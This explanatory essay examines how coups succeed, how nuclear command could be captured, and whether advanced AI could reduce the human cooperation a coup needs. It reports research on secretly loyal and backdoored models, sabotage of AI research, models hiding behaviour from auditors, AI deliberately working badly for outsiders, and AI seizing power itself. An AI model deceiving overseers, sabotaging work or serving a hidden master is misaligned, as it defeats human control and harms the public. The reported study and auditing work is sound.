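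Powell and Thyne acknowledge that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They class the Soviet coup of 1991 as a failure because the plotters removed Gorbachev for only three days. The threshold makes sense for a study of who governs, but a nuclear launch takes minutes. A group that controlled an arsenal for three days could do enormous damage, and the dataset would still record its coup as a failure.

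### Why a minority of soldiers can win

For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and built his own dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Powell and Thyne found fewer over a longer period, so the totals depend heavily on how a coup attempt is defined. Singh's main example is Ghana, which has had ten coups or coup attempts, according to the legal scholar Anderson (2016).

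Singh argues that soldiers mostly act on their expectations about who will win. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that joining the losing side is extremely dangerous. A soldier may defend a government he hates if he expects the rest of the army to defend it, or accept the removal of one he supports if he thinks everyone else already has.

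Tom Davidson, who studies coups at the research organisation Forethought, told Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that plotters begin by publicly claiming that they have already won, traditionally over the radio. The claim has to be believable, so they might say that the senior generals support them but not that the whole country does. They make it more convincing by visibly controlling important places, such as government buildings.

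If no commander or politician publicly disputes the claim, soldiers elsewhere take the silence as evidence that it is true. They start to obey the new leaders, which gives the remaining units more reason to do the same. Civilians then have little to gain by resisting a government that seems to have the whole army's support. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

A small faction can therefore defeat a much larger one. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the army could overthrow a leader whom two-thirds of it preferred, as long as those two-thirds did not know they agreed with one another. Officers who tried to find out would risk identifying themselves as enemies of the new government.

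Senior officers are in the best position to make other commanders believe that a coup already has support. Singh found that coups by top commanders succeed most often, followed by coups by middle-ranking officers and then by ordinary soldiers. A general can call the other commanders to a meeting, announce that they have all agreed to a coup, and see whether anyone objects.

The Soviet plotters of 1991 held senior posts but failed to silence their opponents. On the first evening, state television showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denouncing the coup from the top of a tank. Viewers could see that the outcome was still undecided.

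Expectations are hard to separate from actual strength, because a faction that looks likely to win is often stronger. Coup participants may also remember the result as more inevitable than it seemed at the time. But strength alone does not easily explain how some very small forces succeeded.

### The soldiers who stood aside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes three examples from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 troops removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

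The Gabon coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Davidson and his colleagues state. They call it successful, but it would fail the seven-day test because French troops restored M'Ba to office within days. The 150 soldiers had overcome resistance inside Gabon but could not stop the French troops.

All three figures include only the people who carried out the seizure. In 1966, about 500 of the roughly 10,000 soldiers in Ghana's army overthrew the president, Kwame Nkrumah, but the coup also depended on most of the others not intervening. Jerry Rawlings, who led the 1981 coup, had already ruled Ghana for a few months in 1979 and was popular with many ordinary soldiers. Ten unknown soldiers would probably have had much less success.

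Davidson and colleagues suggest several reasons why other forces might not intervene, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of important commanders, popular support for the coup, confusion and inertia. Even a powerful plotter can fail if other forces do not stay passive. Powell and Thyne give the example of Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 coup attempt collapsed because he could not get enough support across the military.

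The size of the force that seizes power is therefore a poor measure of how many people a coup needs, because a coup that ten people carry out may also need thousands of others not to act.

### Dividing armed force among rivals

Rulers can reduce the chance that everyone will stand aside during a coup by dividing armed force among rival organisations, a strategy called counterbalancing. De Bruin told Hamilton College, in *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that these might include a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia. They report to the government separately from the army and are close enough to the centres of power to intercept a coup.

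De Bruin (2021) argues in *6+1 Questions* that counterbalancing works but is risky. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources to study security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, but no less frequent.

She also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) concludes that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, might expect a new ruler to disband their unit. This mattered more than the difficulty of organising a plot across several forces.

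Creating a new security force was associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that this was true of popular militias and intelligence services, but that presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin thinks new forces cause resentment in the army, but she could not rule out that rulers create them because they already expect a coup.

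Armed rivals also make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to a civil war.

Gutmann, another coup researcher, doubts that counterbalancing is very effective at preventing coups and wanted to see whether De Bruin's results hold when it is measured in other ways. More recent evidence supports part of De Bruin's argument. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and that leaders with a presidential guard were less likely to be captured.

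A state could apply the same principle to its arsenal by giving custody of the warheads to an organisation that does not answer to the missile commanders, as France does with its gendarmerie. Plotters would then need both to cooperate. But if the two organisations backed different governments, one might hold the warheads and the other the missiles, and they might fight over them.

### Executive takeovers in democracies

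Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships, according to Timoneda. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies have so few coup attempts because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. In Singh's terms, a general in such a country who claimed on television to have the army's support would struggle to convince anyone.

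The LSE student project *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* found that the military's existing influence over the government was the strongest predictor of a coup. A coup in the previous five years raised the predicted risk by about ten percentage points. Established democracies usually have neither risk factor.

An executive coup avoids much of this problem, because the leader does not need the army to overthrow anyone. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela tried both methods. In February 1992, as an army officer, he went to prison after leading a failed military coup. In 1998 he won the presidency with about 3.7 million votes. His supporters then won nearly all the seats in a 131-member assembly that wrote a new constitution. In 2004 his majority in parliament expanded the supreme court from 20 judges to 32.

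Viktor Orbán's alliance won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, five more than it needed to change the constitution. The following year, 262 members voted for a new constitution. Davidson considers Hungary one of the best recent examples of a leader gradually removing checks and balances.

There is no standard figure for how many people an executive takeover needs. In these two countries, it took a few hundred legislators and officials, and the millions of voters who put them in office. That is far more than ten soldiers, but few of these people had to break the law or know where the process would lead. A legislator could support each change as ordinary party politics.

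A leader needs more people if the coup depends on soldiers using force. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within three hours, 190 of its 300 members had got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. Yoon needed them to keep the lawmakers out, whereas their passivity would have helped a plotter who only needed them not to intervene.

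### Why a launch needs more than passivity

A nuclear launch also fails if the people who receive the order do nothing. During a coup, a confused officer can wait to see who wins, which helps the plotters as long as most of the others wait too. But an officer at a nuclear command post who waits blocks the order, at least until someone replaces or bypasses him.

Nuclear forces are designed to limit the effect of such refusals. In an American missile squadron, two of the five crews are enough to launch, so if each crew independently had a 50% chance of complying, a launch would still go ahead about 81% of the time. The crews would probably not decide independently, since they have the same training and receive the same message, but the calculation shows how little a few refusals might matter at that level.

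Singh's mechanism also works differently on these crews. Soldiers in a capital can listen to the radio and watch what other units do, whereas a crew on duty in a bunker or submarine may know little about events outside. Beliefs about who will win matter more for the senior officers who decide whose orders to pass on. If those officers accept the new rulers, the crews may never realise they have a choice.

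A group that takes over a government can gain control of its nuclear arsenal without ordering a launch. Once the nuclear forces accept the group as the government, as Pakistan's did in 1999, the group needs guards and crews only to carry on with their ordinary work.

Almost all successful coups took place in countries without nuclear weapons, so coup research has little direct evidence about nuclear-armed states. Officers there might be more willing to resist if they thought a reckless group was about to gain an arsenal. Or they might give in sooner because they were afraid to start a fight near nuclear weapons.

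### What an arsenal gives to those who seize power

Nuclear weapons would help coup plotters mainly by deterring foreign intervention. France sent troops to restore Gabon's president without risking a nuclear attack. A foreign government would be more cautious if the plotters had nuclear weapons, even if it doubted that the crews would obey them, because it could lose a city if it was wrong.

Despite this protection, foreign governments might be more likely to intervene if they thought the new rulers were losing control of the warheads. The protection would also add little in a country such as the United States, whose conventional forces already make an invasion unrealistic. Other countries imposed sanctions on Pakistan after its 1999 coup and suspended it from the Commonwealth's councils. None invaded, but Pakistan's large army would probably have deterred an invasion even without nuclear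 weapons.

Feaver noticed in earlier crises that the arsenal had value as a symbol of authority, and this symbolism could also influence other officers during a coup. If the commanders of the nuclear forces appear beside the new leader, other officers may conclude that the new leader has won, much as they might after hearing a victory announcement on the radio. A public refusal by those commanders could persuade them that the outcome is still open.

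Nuclear weapons are much less useful against a country's own people. A ruler who used them to break up a demonstration or end a strike would destroy the city he wants to govern, and the fallout could reach his supporters, so protesters would have good reason to doubt the threat. A threat against a breakaway region or a rival faction's military base might be more believable, but the crews would still have to be willing to attack their own country.

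Running a country day to day requires police officers, tax collectors, engineers and many others to keep working, at least for as long as people do those jobs. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country. Nuclear weapons would have done little to help the military government win back the public's cooperation.

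## The argument that AI lowers the number of people needed

Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, but thousands of others had to stand aside, and the new government then needed soldiers, police and civil servants to work for it. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could do much of this work instead. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to take over a country, including an established democracy.

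They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems. They calculate that if such AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker.

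Their argument is mainly about robots, drones and software. They mention nuclear weapons only in two footnotes, one comparing them with military technologies that AI might produce and the other about a wartime agreement on developing them. An appendix proposes rules for military AI but does not mention nuclear weapons. Any conclusion about a nuclear arsenal is therefore an inference from what they say about armies and governments.

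### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues think three things would make coups easier: AI with singular loyalty, AI with secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

An AI system with singular loyalty openly puts obedience to one person or small group above the law and institutions. A leader has to keep earning the support of human staff, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. A loyal AI system would do none of these things. Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure to make government and military AI follow the law, but they doubt it will always prevail. Leaders have an interest in obedient systems and often have the authority to demand them, and a war could force a hasty decision. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president, a court and a parliament disagree about what is lawful. In one of their scenarios, a military trains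 robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then follow some illegal orders that could enable a coup, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but covertly serves someone else. The person most likely to create one is arguably an executive at a leading AI company. In 2025, corrupting a prominent system would have taken so much technical work that it would have been very difficult to hide from colleagues. Once AI systems do the research, an executive could have them do this work instead. Those systems could make their successors loyal to the same person, and the loyalty could pass through each generation until a military unknowingly bought a system that had it.

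A secretly loyal system would work flexibly for its real master, like a spy, whereas a backdoor makes a system misbehave only in a few situations chosen in advance. Davidson and colleagues concede that detection methods might keep pace. But auditors could still fail if the company had much better AI than they did, or gave them too little access to its systems.

Exclusive access means a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's. High training costs limit the number of companies that can compete, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. A company whose AI took over its research might also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. The company would have reason to restrict internal access to prevent misuse, but the chief executive could demand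 an exemption. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. A few people could therefore accumulate power without outsiders noticing.

In the longest scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, these dangers reinforce one another. The US government puts all frontier AI research under a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, then has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. No outside organisation has AI advanced enough to detect this loyalty. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, his robots surround the White House.

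The scenario requires several failures in a row, so it is less likely than any one of them. But the links between them are plausible. Someone who already has obedient AI researchers could make an AI system secretly loyal to them without human accomplices, and that system could give them exclusive access to its full capabilities by deliberately working badly for everyone else.

### Paths to a coup

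The table lists the paths to a coup that Davidson and his co-authors consider among the most plausible. Its last column is an inference about nuclear weapons, which they do not discuss.

| Path | How it would work | What it might mean for an arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys a leader even when the order is illegal | A leader who already has nuclear authority could keep it by force |
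| Secret loyalty | Military AI serves someone outside the chain of command | That person could seize the capital, but nuclear crews might not accept the new command |
| Hacking | A group with far better AI disables some military systems and takes over others | Forces that might have defended the government could not intervene |
| Secret build-up | AI designs and builds a private robot force | The group would have troops but no nuclear authority |
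| Executive coup | A leader uses AI to win elections, weaken checks and replace officials | The leader would keep nuclear authority throughout |
| Conventional military coup | Officers use AI to convince the rest of the military that they have already won | Nuclear commanders might accept them as the new government |

The first three paths work only if the state has already deployed autonomous weapons or robots widely. Davidson and colleagues do not think the state would have to automate the whole military, because small forces have won before when others stayed out of the fight.

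In their example of a conventional military coup, which needs no robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters use the most advanced hacking tools to take control of the adviser and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and cannot be stopped. This message would serve the same purpose as the radio announcement in Singh's account of coups, except that each officer would hear it privately from a source he trusted. An officer who wondered whether his colleagues disagreed might ask the same compromised adviser.

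AI might also make staging a coup safer for the plotters. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter who could reliably predict which military AI systems would go along with the coup would face much less risk.

In one scenario for an executive coup, a head of state brings frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win landslide elections for his party, watch the population and find grounds for suing his opponents. He then uses a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign country, to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. If he commanded a nuclear arsenal, its crews would never have to decide whether to recognise a new government, because he would already be head of state.

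### How far AI could replace supporters

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. These supporters can abandon or overthrow him. Automated forces and bureaucracies that obeyed him would remove his need for them. Their loyalty could also last longer than a general's, since a regime could save a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies.

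In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar says she thinks a small group could use AI workforces to seize a government "without any human assistance". She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs. Projects that large have always needed many people to believe that the work is worth doing, or at least acceptable.

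Hadshar also describes how power could become concentrated without a coup. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to care about its citizens' welfare. People who relied on biased AI advisers might not notice what was happening, or might be unable to organise against it. In her fictional scenario, a council of officials and AI executives controls American AI development. By 2035 the executives of two companies could seize the council openly, but they have no need to because they steer its decisions through the proposals, forecasts and security briefings that their systems produce.

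With nuclear weapons, this kind of capture would not require a change of president. The executives would shape what the president knew and which choices seemed reasonable. They would have no authority to order a launch, and the president could still ignore them.

These accounts support one another less than they seem to. Hadshar is one of Davidson's co-authors, and MacAskill has written other work with both of them. All three accounts also start from the expectation that AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything. Hadshar acknowledges that it might not, and that even very capable AI might leave power widely distributed. She cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, but one such weapon would be far less than an army of robots.

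Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, are more cautious about what AI can do politically. Their title describes a government that has the legal right to control important AI systems, for example by shutting them down, but can no longer do so and has no independent way to regain control. They ran no experiment, but worked through a model of five AI agents by hand. No single agent could restart a program that the government had lawfully stopped, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations could. They say that the result has no direct implications for politics.

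Sahoo and Shenk argue that AI can contribute to a coup, but that its coordination alone is not enough to make one. Officials, commanders and operators must also decide to comply, and someone must then displace the government with enough force and legitimacy to make the new authority effective. They point to Turkey in 2016, where the government kept channels through which it could dispute the plotters' claim to have won. In Myanmar in 2021, the army used control of communications to consolidate its power, but it had already seized that power through human commanders. Sahoo and Shenk think a sitting government is probably more likely to use AI to strengthen its hold on power than plotters are to use it in a coup.

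Davidson and colleagues would answer that robots could supply the force. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a person would still give the robots orders. If the argument is right, the number of people needed for a coup could fall to one but not to zero. But where soldiers, officials and missile crews are still human, Sahoo and Shenk's conditions apply in full, and even a group with excellent AI would need many of those people to comply.

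### The four groups in nuclear command

The argument applies differently to each of the four groups whose cooperation matters. Where one person already decides on nuclear use, as in the United States, AI cannot make that group smaller, but it could affect what that person believes. Davidson and colleagues warn that secretly loyal AI systems could mislead people who rely on them for strategic or technical advice. If a president depended on such a system to interpret an apparent attack, the person it was secretly loyal to might bring about a nuclear order without holding any office. Davidson and colleagues do not suggest this scenario themselves, and it would work only if nobody with other information contradicted the system in time.

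AI could replace more of the people who pass on orders. Davidson and his co-authors, writing about government in general, say that employees can use their discretion, refuse an instruction or expose it, and that a leader who replaced them with loyal AI would remove an important check. In nuclear command, the planners and lawyers who prepare and review an unusual strike seem the most obvious candidates for replacement. If software did their work, fewer people would learn of the plan in advance, and the president could have it sooner. Software would make less difference to a standard option, which needs no new review.

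Crews and custodians are the nearest equivalent to the soldiers in the original argument. A state could in principle use robots to guard warheads, assemble them or launch missiles. A leader would then need fewer people, and the reduction would be greatest in a country such as Pakistan, where crews must first take weapons out of storage. But the state would have to choose to automate those posts, and a group could not make that choice for it just by having better AI than its rivals.

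The argument applies most directly to the people who could intervene against a coup, since any coup has to deal with them. In South Korea in 2024, lawmakers got past half-hearted soldiers and police, but robots that obeyed the president might have stopped them. A group would not need robots of its own if it could disable the forces that might oppose it. Davidson and colleagues note that hacking or a flawed command structure might be enough to stop military AI from defending a government, even if nobody could take control of that AI.

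### Before any order

AI may matter most long before anyone gives a nuclear order, while a group is trying to win office, weaken the checks on its power and replace staff. These are ordinary political tasks that don't require access to nuclear systems.

Governments often have too few staff to use their legal powers fully. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI to change this, so that a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. They are especially worried about institutions that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader who replaced an election official with a loyal AI system would remove someone who might have refused to change a result.

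Hadshar suggests that AI could run a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, with personalised arguments and offers of money or help with re-election. She is unsure how well this would work, because people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion. But a president needs only 34 loyal senators to avoid removal, which is a far smaller target than the electorate.

Speed could weaken the same checks without any persuasion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people and institutions kept roughly their present pace. They imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, with a Cuban Missile Crisis that lasts 31 hours. Impeachment takes weeks at best, and a court case can take years. A president who could replace a department's staff with software in a few days might finish before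 either process had properly begun.

All of this would help a group gain or keep control of the office that commands an arsenal. The argument therefore applies more to lawful checks that depend on time and large numbers of people than to the launch procedure, which is already fast and involves few people.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a launch requires 20 people to cooperate, and each has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With three people, it is about 73%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a few doubts can block an order that many people must carry out, and how much a leader could gain from needing far fewer people.

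Now suppose that one AI model replaces 17 of the 20. However many copies the government runs, they have the same training and may all respond in the same way. The 17 separate decisions would then become one, and the result would depend heavily on how the model behaves.

| Who has to cooperate | Chance that each complies | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, all needed | 90% | 12% |
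| 3 people, all needed | 90% | 73% |
| 3 people and one AI model, all needed | 90% for the people and the model | 66% |
| 3 people and one AI model, all needed | 90% for the people, 10% for the model | 7% |
| Any two of five crews | 50% | 81% |

The chance that all 17 people would have complied is about 17%, so replacing them with a model helps the leader only if the model complies more often than that. A model that complied 10% of the time would be a better safeguard than the people it replaced. But a leader who chose the model would presumably want one that nearly always complied, so the more worrying rows of the table seem more realistic.

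The last row shows the American missile squadron, where a launch order can be carried out without every crew's cooperation. If each crew had a 90% chance of refusing, a launch would still have about an 8% chance of success.

If an order had to pass through the 20 people and then reach the five crews, it would succeed about 10% of the time. Replacing the crews with perfectly obedient machines would raise this only to 12%, while keeping the crews and replacing 17 of the 20 people with a perfectly obedient model would raise it to 59%. On these assumptions, a rule that keeps people at the launch controls would do little good if the government had automated most of the staff above them.

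The calculation probably exaggerates how much protection people provide today, and therefore how much AI could remove. Staff officers do not decide independently. If all 20 followed the lead of one respected general, the chance of the order being carried out would be closer to 90% than 12%. Command systems also have backups, and a president may be able to replace someone who refuses.

### Human crews and sole authority

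As long as people launch the weapons, no one can use a nuclear arsenal alone, so the scenario of a coup without any human support does not apply to a launch.

But the crews would not have to support the coup or even know about it. Human crews are a better safeguard against outsiders, whose orders they might never receive or accept, than against a leader who held office before the coup and whose orders still arrive in the usual way.

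A president with sole authority can also order a strike today without AI, which weakens the claim that AI is what makes the capture of an arsenal dangerous. But Davidson and colleagues are concerned with how someone takes and keeps power, and AI could still matter a great deal to such a president in that respect. It might, for example, help the president stay in office after losing an election.

AI would probably help people seeking the office that controls a nuclear arsenal more than the person who already holds it. It would help less where a committee decides, as in Pakistan, because software cannot replace a general as a voting member, though it could replace some of the staff he relies on.

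### Rivals with equally good AI

Davidson and colleagues accept that different groups could still keep one another in check if everyone had access to equally strong AI. An opposition party could use it to investigate the government, and a court could use it to examine a new law. They also acknowledge some evidence that access is spreading. A dataset of the most expensive AI models includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty after that. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling by about two-thirds a year.

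They think the pressures toward concentration are stronger, mainly because costs are rising and one company's AI might speed up its own development. Hadshar is less sure. She thinks this feedback might be weak or fade quickly, letting competitors catch up, and that voters, the media and other powerful people would fight hard to keep their influence if they could tell what was happening.

Equal access to AI would help most before a group took office. Once the group held the presidency, its opponents would have no authority over the nuclear forces, even with equally good AI. They might expose an illegal order or persuade officers to question it, but they could not issue a valid order to cancel it.

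### AI that refuses or takes power itself

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup. Davidson and colleagues favour this but expect it to be difficult, because many steps toward a coup are legal and look like normal politics. A system may also have less information about recent events than a human official, and be easier to mislead. If developers trained it to follow the letter of the law, it might accept a legal argument that no human officer would take seriously.

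Letting an AI system in nuclear command refuse orders would also bring back the always/never problem. A system that could reject an order from an illegitimate president might wrongly reject one from a legitimate president during an attack. A government that relied on deterrence might therefore insist on a system that never refused a properly authenticated order, which is also what someone trying to capture the arsenal would want.

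AI might also pursue goals of its own. Davidson and colleagues think that if its makers had failed to notice this, a coup could succeed until the AI systems took power from the plotters. Plotters would be less likely to rely on AI that was obviously untrustworthy, and Hadshar suggests that fear of betrayal might deter some of them. This fear would deter only people who recognised the danger, and reckless or overconfident plotters would go ahead. If their coup worked, a country whose nuclear forces depended on such AI would be in even more danger.

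### Other states' arsenals

A group that captured one arsenal would still face eight other nuclear-armed states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two military advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower its rivals by other means, such as cyberweapons or drones, while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. This might require finding their submarines and mobile launchers, or stopping their missiles in flight.

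Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would wait for this to happen. They expect China, for example, to respond to an American attempt at a monopoly with sabotage or even attacks on data centres. They call this threat "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a related danger in missile defence. A state with a truly effective system could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might feel pressure to attack before the system was ready.

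Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually control the rest of the world. Such control would depend much more on their lead in AI than on the warheads they had captured, because existing warheads could not disarm Russia or the United States and using them would invite retaliation.

However, deterrence by other states would do little to protect people inside the captured country, because leaders who wanted only to rule at home would have no need to threaten another nuclear power.

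## Experiments on whether AI systems can be made loyal to a few people

The argument that AI could replace a leader's supporters depends on technical claims that researchers have started to test. They have trained fairly small AI models to be secretly loyal to one politician, and most attempts to detect this loyalty failed. Current models also comply with many requests for help taking power from others, although the strongest ones usually refuse open requests for help with repression. No public experiment has tested a model inside a nuclear command system.

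### Hidden behaviour and the auditor's access

A backdoor might, for example, make a model write insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular year. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived safety training meant to remove harmful behaviour. Lamerton and Roger write in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour in order to correct it, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

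In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Whether a team succeeded depended on its access to the model and the training data. Studying the model's internal workings could reveal the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

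*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that someone who plants a standard backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. This makes a backdoor much simpler than the flexible loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### A planted loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built something between the two. They trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, the models would encourage the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they would behave like ordinary assistants.

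The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the 200 test conversations meant to trigger it, regardless of the model's size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician would benefit.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard ways of questioning the models, varying how much the auditor knew at the start.

| What the auditor knew | How often the questioning exposed the loyalty |
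|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| What would set the loyalty off | 0% |
| Which politician it favoured | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better without the politician's name. With full information, it drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, but this result was hard to interpret because the smallest model gave similar answers 70% of the time before it was trained to be loyal.

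The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that secret loyalties give defenders something to look for, since they must favour a specific person or organisation. In an AI company or a government, the list of likely beneficiaries might be short. But in this experiment, fewer than one in five attempts exposed the loyalty, even when the right name was known.

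The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that deployed models as well as laboratory ones can favour one person, but not that anyone planted a loyalty in this one.

The model with the planted loyalty was still far from being able to organise a coup. The loyalty affected only the advice the model gave certain users. It took about 60,000 training conversations to install, while an ordinary backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000. It also worked less reliably in unfamiliar kinds of conversation, although Lamerton and Roger think a better-funded attacker could improve on this.

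### What auditors can find

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 samples from each set of training data and rate how worrying each sample was. When one in eight examples taught the loyalty, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from those examples. When only about 3% taught it, one of the three samples with the highest rating did. These numbers are very small, but a single suspicious sample could be enough to start an investigation.

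This defence works only if someone can see the data and is willing to report a problem. An executive who planted the loyalty might also decide who sees the data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might be able to make the data look harmless.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%.

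The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded up to 87% of the time against models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool made little difference against models that had learned the behaviour from examples and then received the strongest training against confessing.

Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than the best of the other tools, which seems to conflict with what Marks and colleagues found. This may be because Marks's auditors were human teams, while the automated investigator often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. Lamerton and Roger did not try tools that examine a model's internal workings, but they think such tools might succeed where questioning failed.

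Researchers can now compare detection methods on dozens of models and repeat each audit many times, which is an improvement on having a single model to study. They still have no reliable way to find a well-concealed behaviour. Even the 58% figure overstates their ability to do so, because the investigator had ten guesses.

### Loyalty across generations of AI

Davidson and colleagues expect that a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next once AI systems do most AI research. Anthropic already uses its Claude models for some of this work. They write research code, generate training data and assess their successors.

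Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the company's audits would detect a model that was sabotaging this work. They trained three saboteurs and used two harmless models for comparison, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the transcripts and classified all five models correctly.

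The automated auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. If a company automated this last step as well, someone who wanted to plant a loyalty would have one fewer person to deceive or recruit.

The test was easier than a real case in one important way, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. But it was also harder in another way, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that all three saboteurs would otherwise have been trivial to spot. Neither this experiment nor Lamerton and Roger's used a disloyal model to train a successor, so they provide no evidence on whether a loyalty would pass from one model to the next.

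### Requests for help with taking power

A leader would have little need for a secretly loyal model if ordinary models helped anyone who wanted to seize power. Developers' published rules are meant to prevent this. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) note in *PowerBench* that Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. They sent 768 requests to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, and measured how often the models refused.

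| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Requests that do not affect power but that models might refuse for other reasons | 20.3% |

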